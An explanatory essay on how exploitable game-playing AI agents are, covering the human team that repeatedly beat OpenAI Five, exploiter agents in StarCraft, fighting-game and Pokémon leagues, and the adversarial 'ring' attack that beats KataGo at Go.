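Three paths, called lanes, join the two bases on a Dota map, and creeps from both sides meet and fight along them. Towers guard the lanes and the bases, and a team has to break through them before it can destroy the ancient and win. When no enemy creeps are near, a rule called backdoor protection makes a team's buildings much harder to destroy. Five heroes who attack a base without creeps will therefore do much less damage to its buildings than five who arrive behind a group of creeps.

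ONE Esports describes how the ten-win team made use of this:

1. The players advanced down one lane and attacked its buildings. This was the split-pushing that people were discussing on Reddit.
2. They avoided team fights, in which most or all of the ten heroes meet at once.
3. They killed the bots' creeps before those could reach the human base. Backdoor protection then stayed on, and the bots could not break through.
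4. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to hit a building and run.
5. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the bots' ancient had lost its outer defences, they destroyed it quickly, and the bots did too little to protect it.

Avoiding fights kept the bots from doing what they did best. Dotabuff (2019), a Dota statistics site, had attributed their victory over the world champions, OG, mostly to split-second decisions about which enemy to attack together, when to cast spells, and how long a hero could survive. The bots reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average. Przemysław Dębiak of OpenAI wrote in nadipity's thread that five bots advancing together were much more frightening than five people doing the same, because the bots coordinated so well.

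Killing the creeps also undermined another of the bots' strengths. Against OG, a dead bot would often pay to return to the game at once, and Dotabuff noticed that this helped the bots keep their creeps advancing in nearly every lane. Creeps open the way to buildings, so a team that kept killing them could leave all five bots stuck at a protected tower, with no one to use their superior fighting ability against, while the humans took towers elsewhere.

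The players who used creep pulling to beat the one-on-one bot in 2017 had done something similar, attacking its tower and leaving its hero alone. The bots were excellent fighters in both games, but a team can lose or skip most of the fights and still win by destroying the enemy ancient first.

### Why training might have missed it

The method exploited a weakness similar to one OpenAI saw early in training. Berner and colleagues report that the early agent preferred large fights to gathering resources, and fell far behind when the enemy avoided fights at the start of the game. Later versions gathered resources when they were behind and fought when they were ahead, but they still relied heavily on large group battles.

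The agent trained only against copies of itself, which probably shared its tendency to fight. If so, it would have played very few games against a team that hid, refused to fight for half an hour and attacked only buildings. It may also have had little practice at abandoning its other objectives to save its ancient from a few heroes while it was otherwise doing well. A main exploiter like those in AlphaStar's league would have been strongly rewarded for winning with such a plan, but it might not have found one.

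Dębiak also mentioned that OpenAI Five greatly underestimated how well a five-hero push would work against humans. It had only ever played itself, so it expected people to defend as well as it did.

Someone in the thread asked whether training by small adjustments could ever take the bots from pushing as five to split-pushing, since the two are so different. Susan Zhang of OpenAI replied that nobody could say how far apart the two strategies were for the network. A switch that looks large to a person might take only a small change in the network's parameters. Her reply leaves open whether the bots failed to learn split-pushing because it was hard to reach or because nothing in self-play rewarded it.

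Invisibility was an older problem, which PC Gamer had noticed at the August 2018 match. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote on Twitter that the hand-scripted parts of the system were a clear weakness that training would not change, but that the bots could still learn to handle invisibility. The two problems are hard to separate, because a team needs special wards or other items to see an invisible enemy, and according to nadipity, scripts decided when the bots bought wards. The network could learn to place its wards better or to run sooner, but not to buy more wards when the humans kept turning invisible.

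### What ten straight wins prove

Luck alone does not plausibly explain the streak. At the average human win rate of 0.58%, the chance of winning any particular ten games in a row is about 4 in 10<sup>23</sup>. At the 1.02% rate for finished games, it is still only about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>.

But these figures show only that the ten-win team was better than average. A fairer comparison is with the other teams that won. GamesBeat gives a 24% win rate for all the winning teams together. If the ten-win team had that same chance of winning each game, the probability of ten wins in a row would be about 1 in 10,000, even with 175 games in which the streak could begin. So this team had a better method than most of the other winners, or more skill in carrying it out.

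How often would it have gone on winning? If its true win rate was $w$, and the same in every game, the chance of ten straight wins is $w^{10}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$w=0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.74,$$

which is the usual one-sided 95% lower bound. A team with a win rate below 74% would win a given set of ten games less than one time in twenty.

That bound is too high, because nobody chose the ten games in advance. People noticed this team *because* it had won ten in a row. With thousands of teams playing, the luckiest of them will look better than it is. A crude but safe correction divides the 5% by the number of places where such a streak could have turned up:

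| What the correction allows for | Lower bound on the win rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing: ten games chosen in advance | 74% |
| The best result among 3,193 teams, each judged on ten set games | 33% |
| A streak starting at any of the 7,257 games | 30% |

The last two bounds are very cautious because they treat every team in the event as a serious candidate for a streak, although most teams played two games and left. The team's true win rate is probably well above 30%, and even the most cautious bound is about fifty times the human average. The streak alone does not quite prove that the team was the favourite against OpenAI Five.

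ONE Esports says the team kept using the same strategy, and each part of it fits a known weakness in the bots. That makes luck a less likely explanation for the wins. The team plausibly won most of its games once it had settled on this strategy, though 60% and 90% would both be believable win rates.

The team's other results would be much more informative, but ONE Esports does not name the team, and neither it nor GamesBeat gives the five players' ratings or how many games they lost before and after the streak. Engadget reports that ten of the 42 human wins belonged to this team. If those were its only wins, it lost every other game it played. Twenty losses before the streak would not count much against the method, since the players could have spent those games working it out, but five losses immediately after it would be a bad sign. If the streak ended only because the Arena closed, the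 ten wins might even understate the team's ability.

The size of the team's win rate matters because exploitability depends on the best possible opponent. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, an opponent who wins a share $w$ of games scores $2w-1$ on average. A 74% win rate would mean an exploitability of at least 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. OpenAI Five's wins against everyone else do not lower this number. If the team's real win rate was below 50%, its games would show only that OpenAI Five was easier to beat than its overall record suggests.

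### Brockman's conclusion

In a statement to GamesBeat, Brockman described the Arena as a massive test of whether OpenAI Five was exploitable, with the whole internet trying to break it. He said the Dota community had worked together and catalogued its weaknesses, and that it still had more to learn. But nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-written game bots. He saw this as a reason to be more confident that developers could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert.

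A good deal of evidence supports the narrow claim about ease. The crowd at The International in 2017 won about one in twenty games against the one-on-one bot, possibly more. People in the Arena won one in 170, or one in 98 excluding abandoned games. Some of this difference must come from the game itself, because it is harder to get five people to carry out a trick than one. But an exploit as simple as leading creeps around the map would surely have spread through those Reddit threads in an afternoon and produced far more than 42 wins.

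Players discussed split-pushing in the threads, but knowing the strategy evidently wasn't enough to make wins common. A team had to kill creeps deep in dangerous territory, notice when five very fast opponents were coming, leave in time and repeat this, probably for most of an hour. One mistake could lead to a team fight that favored the bots.

On the opposite reading, one team's ten consecutive wins are the Arena's most relevant result. OpenAI wanted to know whether anyone could reliably beat OpenAI Five, so a method that only a few skilled teams can use still counts. ONE Esports describes a single repeatable plan, which the team used to beat a system that had just defeated the world champions. Exploitability, as the term is used here, doesn't depend on how hard the best response is to play or how few people can play it. The main text of the paper by Berner and colleagues gives the totals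 of 42 losses and 29 teams, but doesn't mention that one team accounted for ten of those losses, or 24%.

The results are compatible with both Brockman's claim and this one, which differ on what to expect from a longer test. The Arena lasted a little over three days. Most teams had two or three games to experiment, and GamesBeat's most devoted player spent nearly 30 hours on the bots, enough for about forty full-length games. In an interview that Irpan quotes, OG's Johan Sundstein thought his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty games. He believed the bots had flaws in how they dealt with vision, meaning what each side can see, which is close to the weakness the ten-win team exploited with invisibility. If the Arena had stayed open for a month, other good teams would have had time to copy and practise the method, and the human win rate would very likely have risen.

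The event also used a restricted version of Dota, in which people could play only the 17 heroes that OpenAI Five supported. Any claim about robustness from the Arena results is therefore limited to that version. One participant in the Reddit thread argued that a bigger choice of heroes would have made weaknesses such as split-pushing much easier to exploit.

The bots never got a chance to respond, because OpenAI switched off the training run on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed. When Pajkatt beat the one-on-one bot in 2017 with an early magic wand, OpenAI added the wand to its training, and the same approach might have worked here. Training against opponents that refused to fight and went straight for buildings would have rewarded OpenAI Five for guarding its ancient, though it is unknown whether it could have learned this without getting worse at something else. The ten wins are therefore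 evidence that the team could reliably beat a frozen version of OpenAI Five, but they are little evidence of how the team would have done against one that was allowed to adapt.

### Were these teams weaker than the bots?

OpenAI Five and the team that beat it ten times had no common rating to show which was stronger overall. The bots' 99.4% record doesn't show this either, because anyone could play against them, and a top professional team might also have won nearly all of its games against the same opponents.

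The bots' results against professionals are better evidence. Between October 2018 and April 2019 they played four professional teams and won every game. But they played each team only a few times, so this is also a fairly short winning streak, and it combines results from different opponents and several versions of the bots.

To call the ten-win team weaker overall, one would also want to know how it did against those professionals. If Alliance or OG would usually have beaten it, there was a cycle like the one with exploiter E in the five-player example: the bots beat the professionals, the professionals beat the ten-win team, and the ten-win team beat the bots. But nobody has reported a game between the ten-win team and either professional team. The winning players' average of 6,500 doesn't settle the question, because it covers 115 people and the ten-win team's five players could be well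 above or below it.

Alpha Red is a doubtful case for a different reason. This professional team won once, with a kill score of 34–24, which suggests plenty of fighting, and nothing about the game points to a trick. A good team will sometimes beat a better one. That could explain the wins of all 24 or more teams that won exactly once, so those upsets are not evidence of a particular weakness.

The ten-win team built its whole plan around not having to fight the bots, which suggests that its players thought they were worse at fighting. In that limited sense they were probably the weaker side. But they were much better at deciding where on the map to be, and it isn't obvious why only skill at fighting should count as strength. GamesBeat reports that OpenAI meant to use the Arena games to study how far its bots were making such large-scale decisions, rather than relying on snap judgements and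 taking whatever opportunities came up.

Practice may explain the arena wins as much as talent does. The professional teams played only a few games each against the bots, and OG chose its line-up by guessing what might work against them. The ten-win team played at least ten games against an opponent that didn't change, while other players compared notes. OG might have managed the same streak with the same preparation. If so, the ten-win team differed from OG mostly in how well it knew this opponent, and its wins are weak evidence of which team was better at Dota.

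## Exploiters in later StarCraft and fighting-game systems

An exploiter trained alongside OpenAI Five would have had to keep up with a constantly improving target. AlphaStar's main exploiters had trouble doing this, and so did those of two Tencent teams that rebuilt AlphaStar's league with much less computing power. Both Tencent teams changed their exploiters to try to make them effective again.

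### TStarBot-X

The first of these systems, TStarBot-X (2020), played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. According to Han and colleagues, its league generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate. They first copied AlphaStar's method, using one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit.

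Each run would have taken more than ten days if the exploiters had trained for as many steps as AlphaStar's. With shorter runs, the exploiters could "hardly catch up" with the main agent, and the problem grew worse as training continued. In the final system, an exploiter trained for at most 153 million steps before its next save. The learning algorithm used each piece of recorded play about five times, so those steps covered about 31 million different decisions. A full run of an AlphaStar main exploiter covered about 65 times as many.

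TStarBot-X's exploiters also started from a lower skill level than AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's imitation networks played at Diamond level on Battle.net, while TStarBot-X's lost about half their games to players in Platinum, the division below. Han and colleagues suspect that their smaller network and narrower set of human games caused the gap. After each reset, an exploiter had to improve from this lower level again.

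Han and colleagues designed three new kinds of exploiter to deal with this. One kind, the specific exploiter, starts from an imitation network trained further on human games with a particular unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks (flying units) or an early attack with workers. It has less to explore because it starts with a rough version of the intended play.

After each save, an evolutionary exploiter continues from whichever past evolutionary exploiter has the best win rate against the current main agent, rather than going back to an imitation network. This produces strong opponents, but if the saves are too frequent, the league fills with near-copies of one strategy. Han and colleagues found that this disrupted the main agent's training.

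An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues only from a saved version that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent, so that the starting point is slightly weaker than the main agent but still a threat. A version that wins more often is set aside until the main agent has partly countered it. In the paper's example, the exploiter's second version wins more than half its games, so the third starts again from the imitation network. By the time the third is finished, the main agent has improved and the second wins only 48% of its games, while the third wins 40%. The fourth version therefore continues from the second, whose win rate is closest to 50%.

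The full run lasted 57 days and used eight adaptive exploiters, six of which also specialized in a unit or strategy. The exploiters stayed competitive with the main agent throughout. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against nearly every saved player, but it still lost most of its games against a few recent exploiters.

Continued training clearly helped these exploiters keep up, but their results are hard to compare with AlphaStar's because TStarBot-X's main agent had far less training and may have been an easier target.

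In a separate week-long test, Han and colleagues compared the new league with their copy of AlphaStar's league. The new league as a whole was only slightly stronger, but its main agents were clearly better, even though each of its exploiters had half as many processors as each exploiter in the copy. The variety of the exploiters probably mattered more here than their individual strength.

TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four strong human players, two of them Grandmasters. The Grandmaster who beat it in one of their five games thought it was bad at multitasking and at handling attacks in several places. TLO had made much the same complaint about AlphaStar.

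### ROA-Star's directed exploiters

The other Tencent team, Huang and colleagues, built ROA-Star (2023), which played only Protoss against Protoss. For comparison, they trained their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days with the same computing power. The copy's exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The evidence is a colour-coded chart of results between saved players, with no win rates printed for individual exploiters, so the speed of the decline is hard to judge.

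However, the copy's exploiters began to fail early in its training. In ten days its main agent completed about 9.5 billion steps, or 5% of what AlphaStar's main agents completed in 44 days. AlphaStar kept improving long after that point, so the copy was probably still far from the limit of good play.

Huang and colleagues suggest that AlphaStar's exploiters had too many strategies to search through. The main agents could receive a summary of a human strategy to follow, but the exploiters received none. ROA-Star gave most of its exploiters a strategy from a set of 193 taken from human games, and each of these exploiters kept its strategy until its next reset.

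*Exploitative* exploiters received strategies that the main agent already won with often. They started as copies of the current main agent and spent the whole run refining one strategy, so they tended to find weaknesses in how it handled units. *Explorative* exploiters started from the imitation network and received strategies that the main agent had trouble carrying out. They were meant to expose gaps in the main agent's knowledge of strategy. At each reset, an exploiter had a 50% chance of becoming explorative, a 30% chance of becoming exploitative, and a 20% chance of searching freely as in AlphaStar.

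To get an agent to follow an unfamiliar strategy, AlphaStar's method rewarded it for how closely its list of units and buildings matched the target list. But agents learned to collect most of this reward by making the common items and skipping the few that the strategy depended on. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters were rewarded only up to their first mistake, and a second training signal pushed them towards the item they had missed.

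Huang and colleagues tried both methods on six rarely used strategies. Agents trained with AlphaStar's reward never learned to finish any of the six lists correctly. With the new method, agents that got everything else right also made the last item 50% to 80% of the time. Free search had probably been missing whole strategies, including some that a human could copy from a replay.

### A reward for scouting

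ROA-Star's other main addition was meant to fix the poor scouting that Huang and colleagues blamed for AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes. They trained a network on human games to guess what the opponent had built, what it was researching, and whether it had hidden buildings outside its base. During training, the true answers are available, so the error of the guess at time $t$ can be measured by its cross-entropy:

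$$H(t)=-\sum_i y_i(t)\,\log P_i(t),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the true answers and 0 for the others, and $P_i$ is the probability the network gave to each. Every 30 seconds, the agent earned a reward equal to the largest fall in $H$ over that period. Suppose the opponent has a hidden Stargate, which produces aircraft, and a scout's visit raises the network's probability for it from 20% to 80%. That part of the error falls from 1.61 to 0.22, which is worth 1.39. The agent lost nothing if the error rose, since guessing naturally gets harder as a game goes on.

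Agents with the prediction network and scouting reward found new enemy buildings much sooner. They also won more often against four opponents that each followed a fixed strategy. Their win rate rose from 22% to 52% against the one that used teleporting Stalkers, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the other three.

Huang and colleagues then tested the additions separately. After five days of training, they played the main agents from the versions against one another and recorded each agent's worst result.

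| Version | Main agent's worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters following random strategies | 12% |
| With opponent prediction and scouting reward | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star (directed exploiters, prediction and scouting) | 50% |

After ten days, the main agents of ROA-Star and the AlphaStar copy played against every saved player from both leagues. The copy won 70% of its games on average, but only 1% against its hardest opponent. ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent.

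At least one existing player beat the copy's main agent 99% of the time, even though the copy's own exploiters were becoming less effective. Huang and colleagues do not say whether this player was a specialist or a much stronger all-round agent, so the 1% result may not have been an upset. In either case, the main agent still had very large weaknesses for an exploiter to find.

### Repeated games against professionals

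Because a short match gives people little time to find a weakness, Huang and colleagues asked three professionals to play 20 games each against the day-50 version of ROA-Star and encouraged them to try different strategies. The players had two sessions of ten games, a week apart, and could study replays during the breaks. A fourth professional, herO, played two best-of-three matches.

| Professional | World ranking among Protoss players | ROA-Star's wins–losses |
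|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3–2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |

ROA-Star won 35 games and lost 30. Its win rate was highest at the start and fell as the professionals learned about it and tried more strategies. Three of them played 20 games each, and ROA-Star would have won a best-of-five match against each one, so none of them won more than two of their first five games. Jieshi and MacSed must therefore each have won at least eight of their last 15. Likewise, herO lost his first match 2–0 and won the second 2–1.

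This pattern is consistent with the humans learning, but there were too few games to prove it. The three professionals together won at most 6 of their first 15 games (40%) and at least 22 of the other 45 (49%), a difference that could easily be luck. Even if ROA-Star and its four opponents had been evenly matched throughout, ROA-Star would have had a one-in-sixteen chance of starting ahead against all of them.

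Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat ROA-Star continually. That is a fair description of these 65 games, and ROA-Star held off a cannon rush by one of the professionals. But a 10–10 result is consistent with a true win rate between about 27% and 73%, and the trend favoured the humans when the games ended. Each player also had only about three hours of play to find such a strategy, whereas OpenAI Five's visitors shared their discoveries.

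### Using the target's own estimates

Another way to strengthen an exploiter is to let it see what its target expects to happen. Many game-playing agents estimate how well they are likely to do from each position. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, used the frozen main agent's estimates as an extra reward, so that an exploiter gains from any move that makes the main agent's prospects look worse. For every move except the last, the exploiter's reward is

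$$R'_t=R_t-\alpha\gamma\,\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a),$$

where $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, $Q$ is the main agent's estimate for its action $a$ in the next position $s_{t+1}$, $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the hint.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Ubisoft, tested the method in the company's sword-fighting game For Honor. A win was worth 10 points and a loss −10, and $\alpha$ was 0.01. If the main agent's best estimate drops from +6 to −4, the extra term rises from about −0.06 to +0.04, whereas an ordinary exploiter gets no feedback until the duel ends. The researchers also subtracted a constant to keep the extra reward from being positive, because otherwise the exploiter might have learned to prolong the fight to collect it.

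The league with the new exploiters produced 11 successful ones in each of three 24-hour runs. An exploiter counted as successful if it beat the current frozen main agent in 85% of duels. Exploiters with hand-designed rewards for hitting the opponent or avoiding hits produced at most nine successes, and ordinary exploiters produced fewer. In a 100-hour test, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters and the ordinary one produced 13. The main agent from the league with the new exploiters won 80% of 1,000 duels against the main agent from the ordinary league.

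Bairamian and colleagues present the method as a way to learn from less data, but they measured hours rather than games, because computing the extra reward also takes time, so their results don't show how much data it saves. Over 100 hours, the gain in successful exploiters was 23%.

Successes also seem to have become rarer. If the long run began at the pace of the short ones, it produced 11 exploiters on the first day and only five over the next three days. The main agent may account for part of the slowdown, since a new round could begin only after it had learned to beat every saved opponent 85% of the time.

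The main agent's estimates of its chances of winning may also be least useful for finding its worst weaknesses. OpenAI Five's estimates stayed good for much of the games it lost at The International, so they would have done little to steer an exploiter toward playing as those human teams did. Bairamian and colleagues gave the estimates little weight because they are unreliable. In Connect 4, an agent that relied on a flawed estimate alone failed to learn, but one that combined it with the game's actual result learned faster than usual.

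### New exploiters against finished agents

A more direct test is to train a new exploiter against a frozen agent, with no time limit. Zihan Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026), reports such a test in the fighting game Street Fighter II. The experiments come from *FightLadder* (Li and colleagues, 2024), which Ding co-wrote, so the agents tested date from around that time.

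Both sides played the character Ryu. The researchers trained agents with five methods, then froze each method's highest-rated agent for each side of the screen. They trained a new opponent against each frozen agent with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, until the opponent stopped improving. They repeated this three times and averaged the results.

| Training method | Training steps (left/right) | Elo (left/right) | New exploiter's win rate (left/right) |
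|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other | 46M / 46M | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one learning faster | 51M / 46M | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262M / 244M | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 176M / 161M | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| AlphaStar-style league | 647M / 630M | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Training against the game's built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |

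Policy-space response oracles repeatedly add a new agent trained to beat a mix of the existing ones. The new exploiter beat every agent at least 88% of the time. It won 94% of its games against the league's agents, which is an exploitability of at least 0.88 on the scale used earlier, where 1 is the worst possible.

Ding's thesis concludes that methods such as league training make agents more robust than training against the built-in opponent. The improvement is small, though, and the league did no better than the much simpler methods it was compared with, despite using about 14 times as many training steps.

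Human players also beat the agents "rather consistently" with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment, though the agents defended sensibly when a human attacked. The thesis doesn't include win rates or the number of players.

None of these agents was close to AlphaStar's level. The game's built-in opponent had an Elo of 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right, so on the right it was rated above the best agent from every method. Easy exploits are much less surprising in such agents than in one that has beaten world champions. The researchers also didn't rate the new exploiters against other opponents, so an exploiter that won 94% of its games may have been the stronger player overall.

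*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test in Pokémon, with somewhat stronger agents. The researchers used self-play and related methods, but no AlphaStar-style league, to train agents for the official tournament format, in which both players choose their moves at the same time. They then trained exploiters against their four top-rated agents, each trained on a different number of teams. After 3 million steps, the exploiters won about 100% of games against all four.

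Each exploiter started from a network that imitated human players. One of the four targets had beaten that network in 96 of 100 games, but the exploiter still overtook that target after training. Angliss and colleagues don't report how the trained exploiters did against anyone else, so this was again a test of whether the target had a weakness.

Their ordinary results include a clearer upset. Among agents that played a single team, one trained by fictitious play from scratch had an Elo of 1717, but it won 83 of 100 games against an agent rated 1768 that had started from human games. These two formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle with a third agent, rated only 1573, which won 62 of 100 games against the first but lost 83 to the agent rated 1768.

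The top-rated agent also won some games against a player who had qualified for the Pokémon world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. Angliss and colleagues give no game-by-game scores for this, though their description resembles what happened to ROA-Star.

Two studies from 2026 tested league training in other settings. One, *Learning to Contest*, used a task in which six agents share a resource and a selfish one can try to take more than its share. On a measure of how easily agents could be exploited, unprotected agents scored 6. Agents trained against a fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24, and those trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51. Training against exploiters therefore seems to help, at least in a simple task.

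*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several versions of league training in a card game. The version that did best against all four outside opponents, including two language models, finished near the bottom when the league's agents played one another. It had played more of its training games against fixed opponents with very different styles. A league rating can therefore be a poor guide to how an agent handles unfamiliar play, although none of the outside opponents had trained to exploit that version.

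### Why exploiters fade

Exploiters may win less often as training continues because the main agent has few weaknesses left. Alternatively, they may train too briefly, start too far behind the main agent, or look for weaknesses in the wrong places. The two explanations differ on how far the win rate should fall.

In a symmetric game, a perfect exploiter would win at least half its games even against a flawless main agent, because it could copy its target's play. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a learning method for games with hidden information, uses this fact to check its tests. If a trained exploiter does worse against an agent than the agent does against itself, the researchers conclude that the search missed the strongest exploiter, and do not count the agent as unexploitable.

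By this standard, much of the fading in StarCraft was a failure of search. TStarBot-X's early exploiters could hardly catch up with their main agent, and Han and colleagues read DeepMind's published results as showing that AlphaStar's main exploiters rarely caught up either. If so, they were doing worse than copies of the main agent would have done. (For AlphaStar, the comparison is exact only when both sides play the same race.)

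The remedies support the same conclusion. TStarBot-X's exploiters stayed competitive once they could build on earlier runs, and ROA-Star's directed exploiters kept producing evenly matched opponents for a stronger main agent. This evidence is somewhat weaker because exploitative exploiters begin as copies of the main agent, and so start with a win rate of about 50% against it, though the explorative ones had no such advantage. The copy of AlphaStar that won only 1% of games against its worst opponent is stronger evidence, since its exploiters were becoming less effective while it was still very easy to beat.

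The Street Fighter II league is a similar case. At one stage of its training, the current main agent beat the league's main exploiter, which could defeat only older versions. But a new exploiter with unlimited time later beat the league's best agent 94% of the time. Judged by the exploiters in its own league, that agent would have seemed far more robust than it was.

The best evidence for the other explanation comes from Solly, the Liar's Poker agent whose exploiters won less as its training went on. The exploiters always did better than break even, so they pass the check in *NashDreamer*. In the two-player game, the exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands. *Beyond Reasoning* also reports that an exploiter with a network four times as wide did no better, so network size was not the limit. Solly probably had few large weaknesses left, but it played a reduced version of the game with three digits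 per hand, which leaves far less room for an unexplored strategy than StarCraft does.

Both explanations can be partly true. Main agents become harder for a challenger to exploit in a day, but that is weak evidence of how they would fare against one with a month, a better starting point or a good idea of where to look for weaknesses.

An easy first check would be to train deliberately crude exploiters. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026), a study of Street Fighter II agents that choose how long to hold each action, suggests exploiters that hold every action for much too long. An agent that loses to such an opponent must have a large weakness. A win is much weaker evidence that the agent is robust, and only a longer and better search could provide stronger evidence. For the StarCraft systems, this would mean training a new exploiter against the final main agent for weeks, starting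 from human strategies and without resets. Huang and colleagues instead tested their final agent against professionals, who played 20 games each.

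## Weak Go programs that beat KataGo

Few of the winners so far were clearly weak players, but Go provides a much better example of a weak player beating a strong one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo, then the strongest freely available Go program. The same program lost to one of the researchers, a novice.

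In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Because nothing is hidden and players move in turn, Go lacks the features that make cycles common in poker and StarCraft.

KataGo learned mainly by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses both to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

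### Training against a frozen target

The attacking program did much the same job as one of AlphaStar's main exploiters, but its target was a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo.

When Go programs look ahead, they normally assume that the opponent chooses moves the same way they do. The attacker instead predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

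The attacker's network was small and began with random weights, so it would have lost every game to the full KataGo. Wang and colleagues first trained it against a very early version of KataGo with no search. Each time the attacker won more than half its games, they moved it to a later version. Once it reached the final version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

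Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 processor), or 14% of a low estimate of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but these took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so much in the later ones. An earlier copy of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

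After 40% of its training steps, the attacker won consistently when KataGo didn't search, but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. An exploiter with a fixed time limit, like AlphaStar's, might have stopped training at that point, which would have made KataGo look much safer than it was.

### Passing too early

The first successful attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. The attacker took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far stronger. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones could not avoid capture and remove them. The computer rules used here have no such step, and a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones.

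KataGo passed anyway, and the attacker passed too and won. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo did this 247 times. Its network predicted a win by about 134 points on average just before KataGo lost by 86.

KataGo had trained under these rules and was set to play by them, so the losses count, even if they look like a technicality. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker lost every game once Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. Even without this patch, KataGo needed only 32 visits of search to defeat the attacker.

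### The ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. This attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits. It won almost as often against the patched version.

The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer escape. The attacker then captures the whole ring, which is normally large enough to decide the game.

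In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the attacker started the small group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its stones at any time before move 189, with moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

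David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to where it started without the network detecting this, so the network would count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. In one test, changing the colour of a single stone to break the ring barely affected the real position but dramatically changed the estimates of many KataGo versions. The ring shape therefore matters, though the test doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

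### How weak the winner was

The novice on the research team beat the ring attacker twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It still predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, but the researchers doubt that predicting human moves more accurately would have helped much.

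*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is about 1,250 Elo points above the highest rating any human had reached. The Elo formula predicts that a human with that rating would win about one game in 1,300 against it, but the beginner-level attacker won 97% of its games.

Novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else. This is an extreme form of the pattern shown by exploiter E in the five-player example. The evidence is also far stronger than ten straight wins against OpenAI Five. After 1,000 games, the attacker's true win rate is almost certainly between 96% and 98.5%, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.92.

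The result is evidence against a strong version of the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts that such strategies are very rare at the highest levels of play. However, KataGo may be further from perfect play than its rating suggests. The attacker did much worse against a very early, weaker version of KataGo, which made so many unnecessary defensive moves that it often saved its stones by accident.

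### Giving KataGo more search

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. Its win rate fell from 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used 600 visits throughout, so it didn't win by looking further ahead.

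The team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But these games were against an early copy of the attacker, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final attacker set deeper traps. Against KataGo with ten million visits, it could capture the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier games. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

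### People and other Go programs

The expert learned the ring method by studying the attacker's games, then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone.

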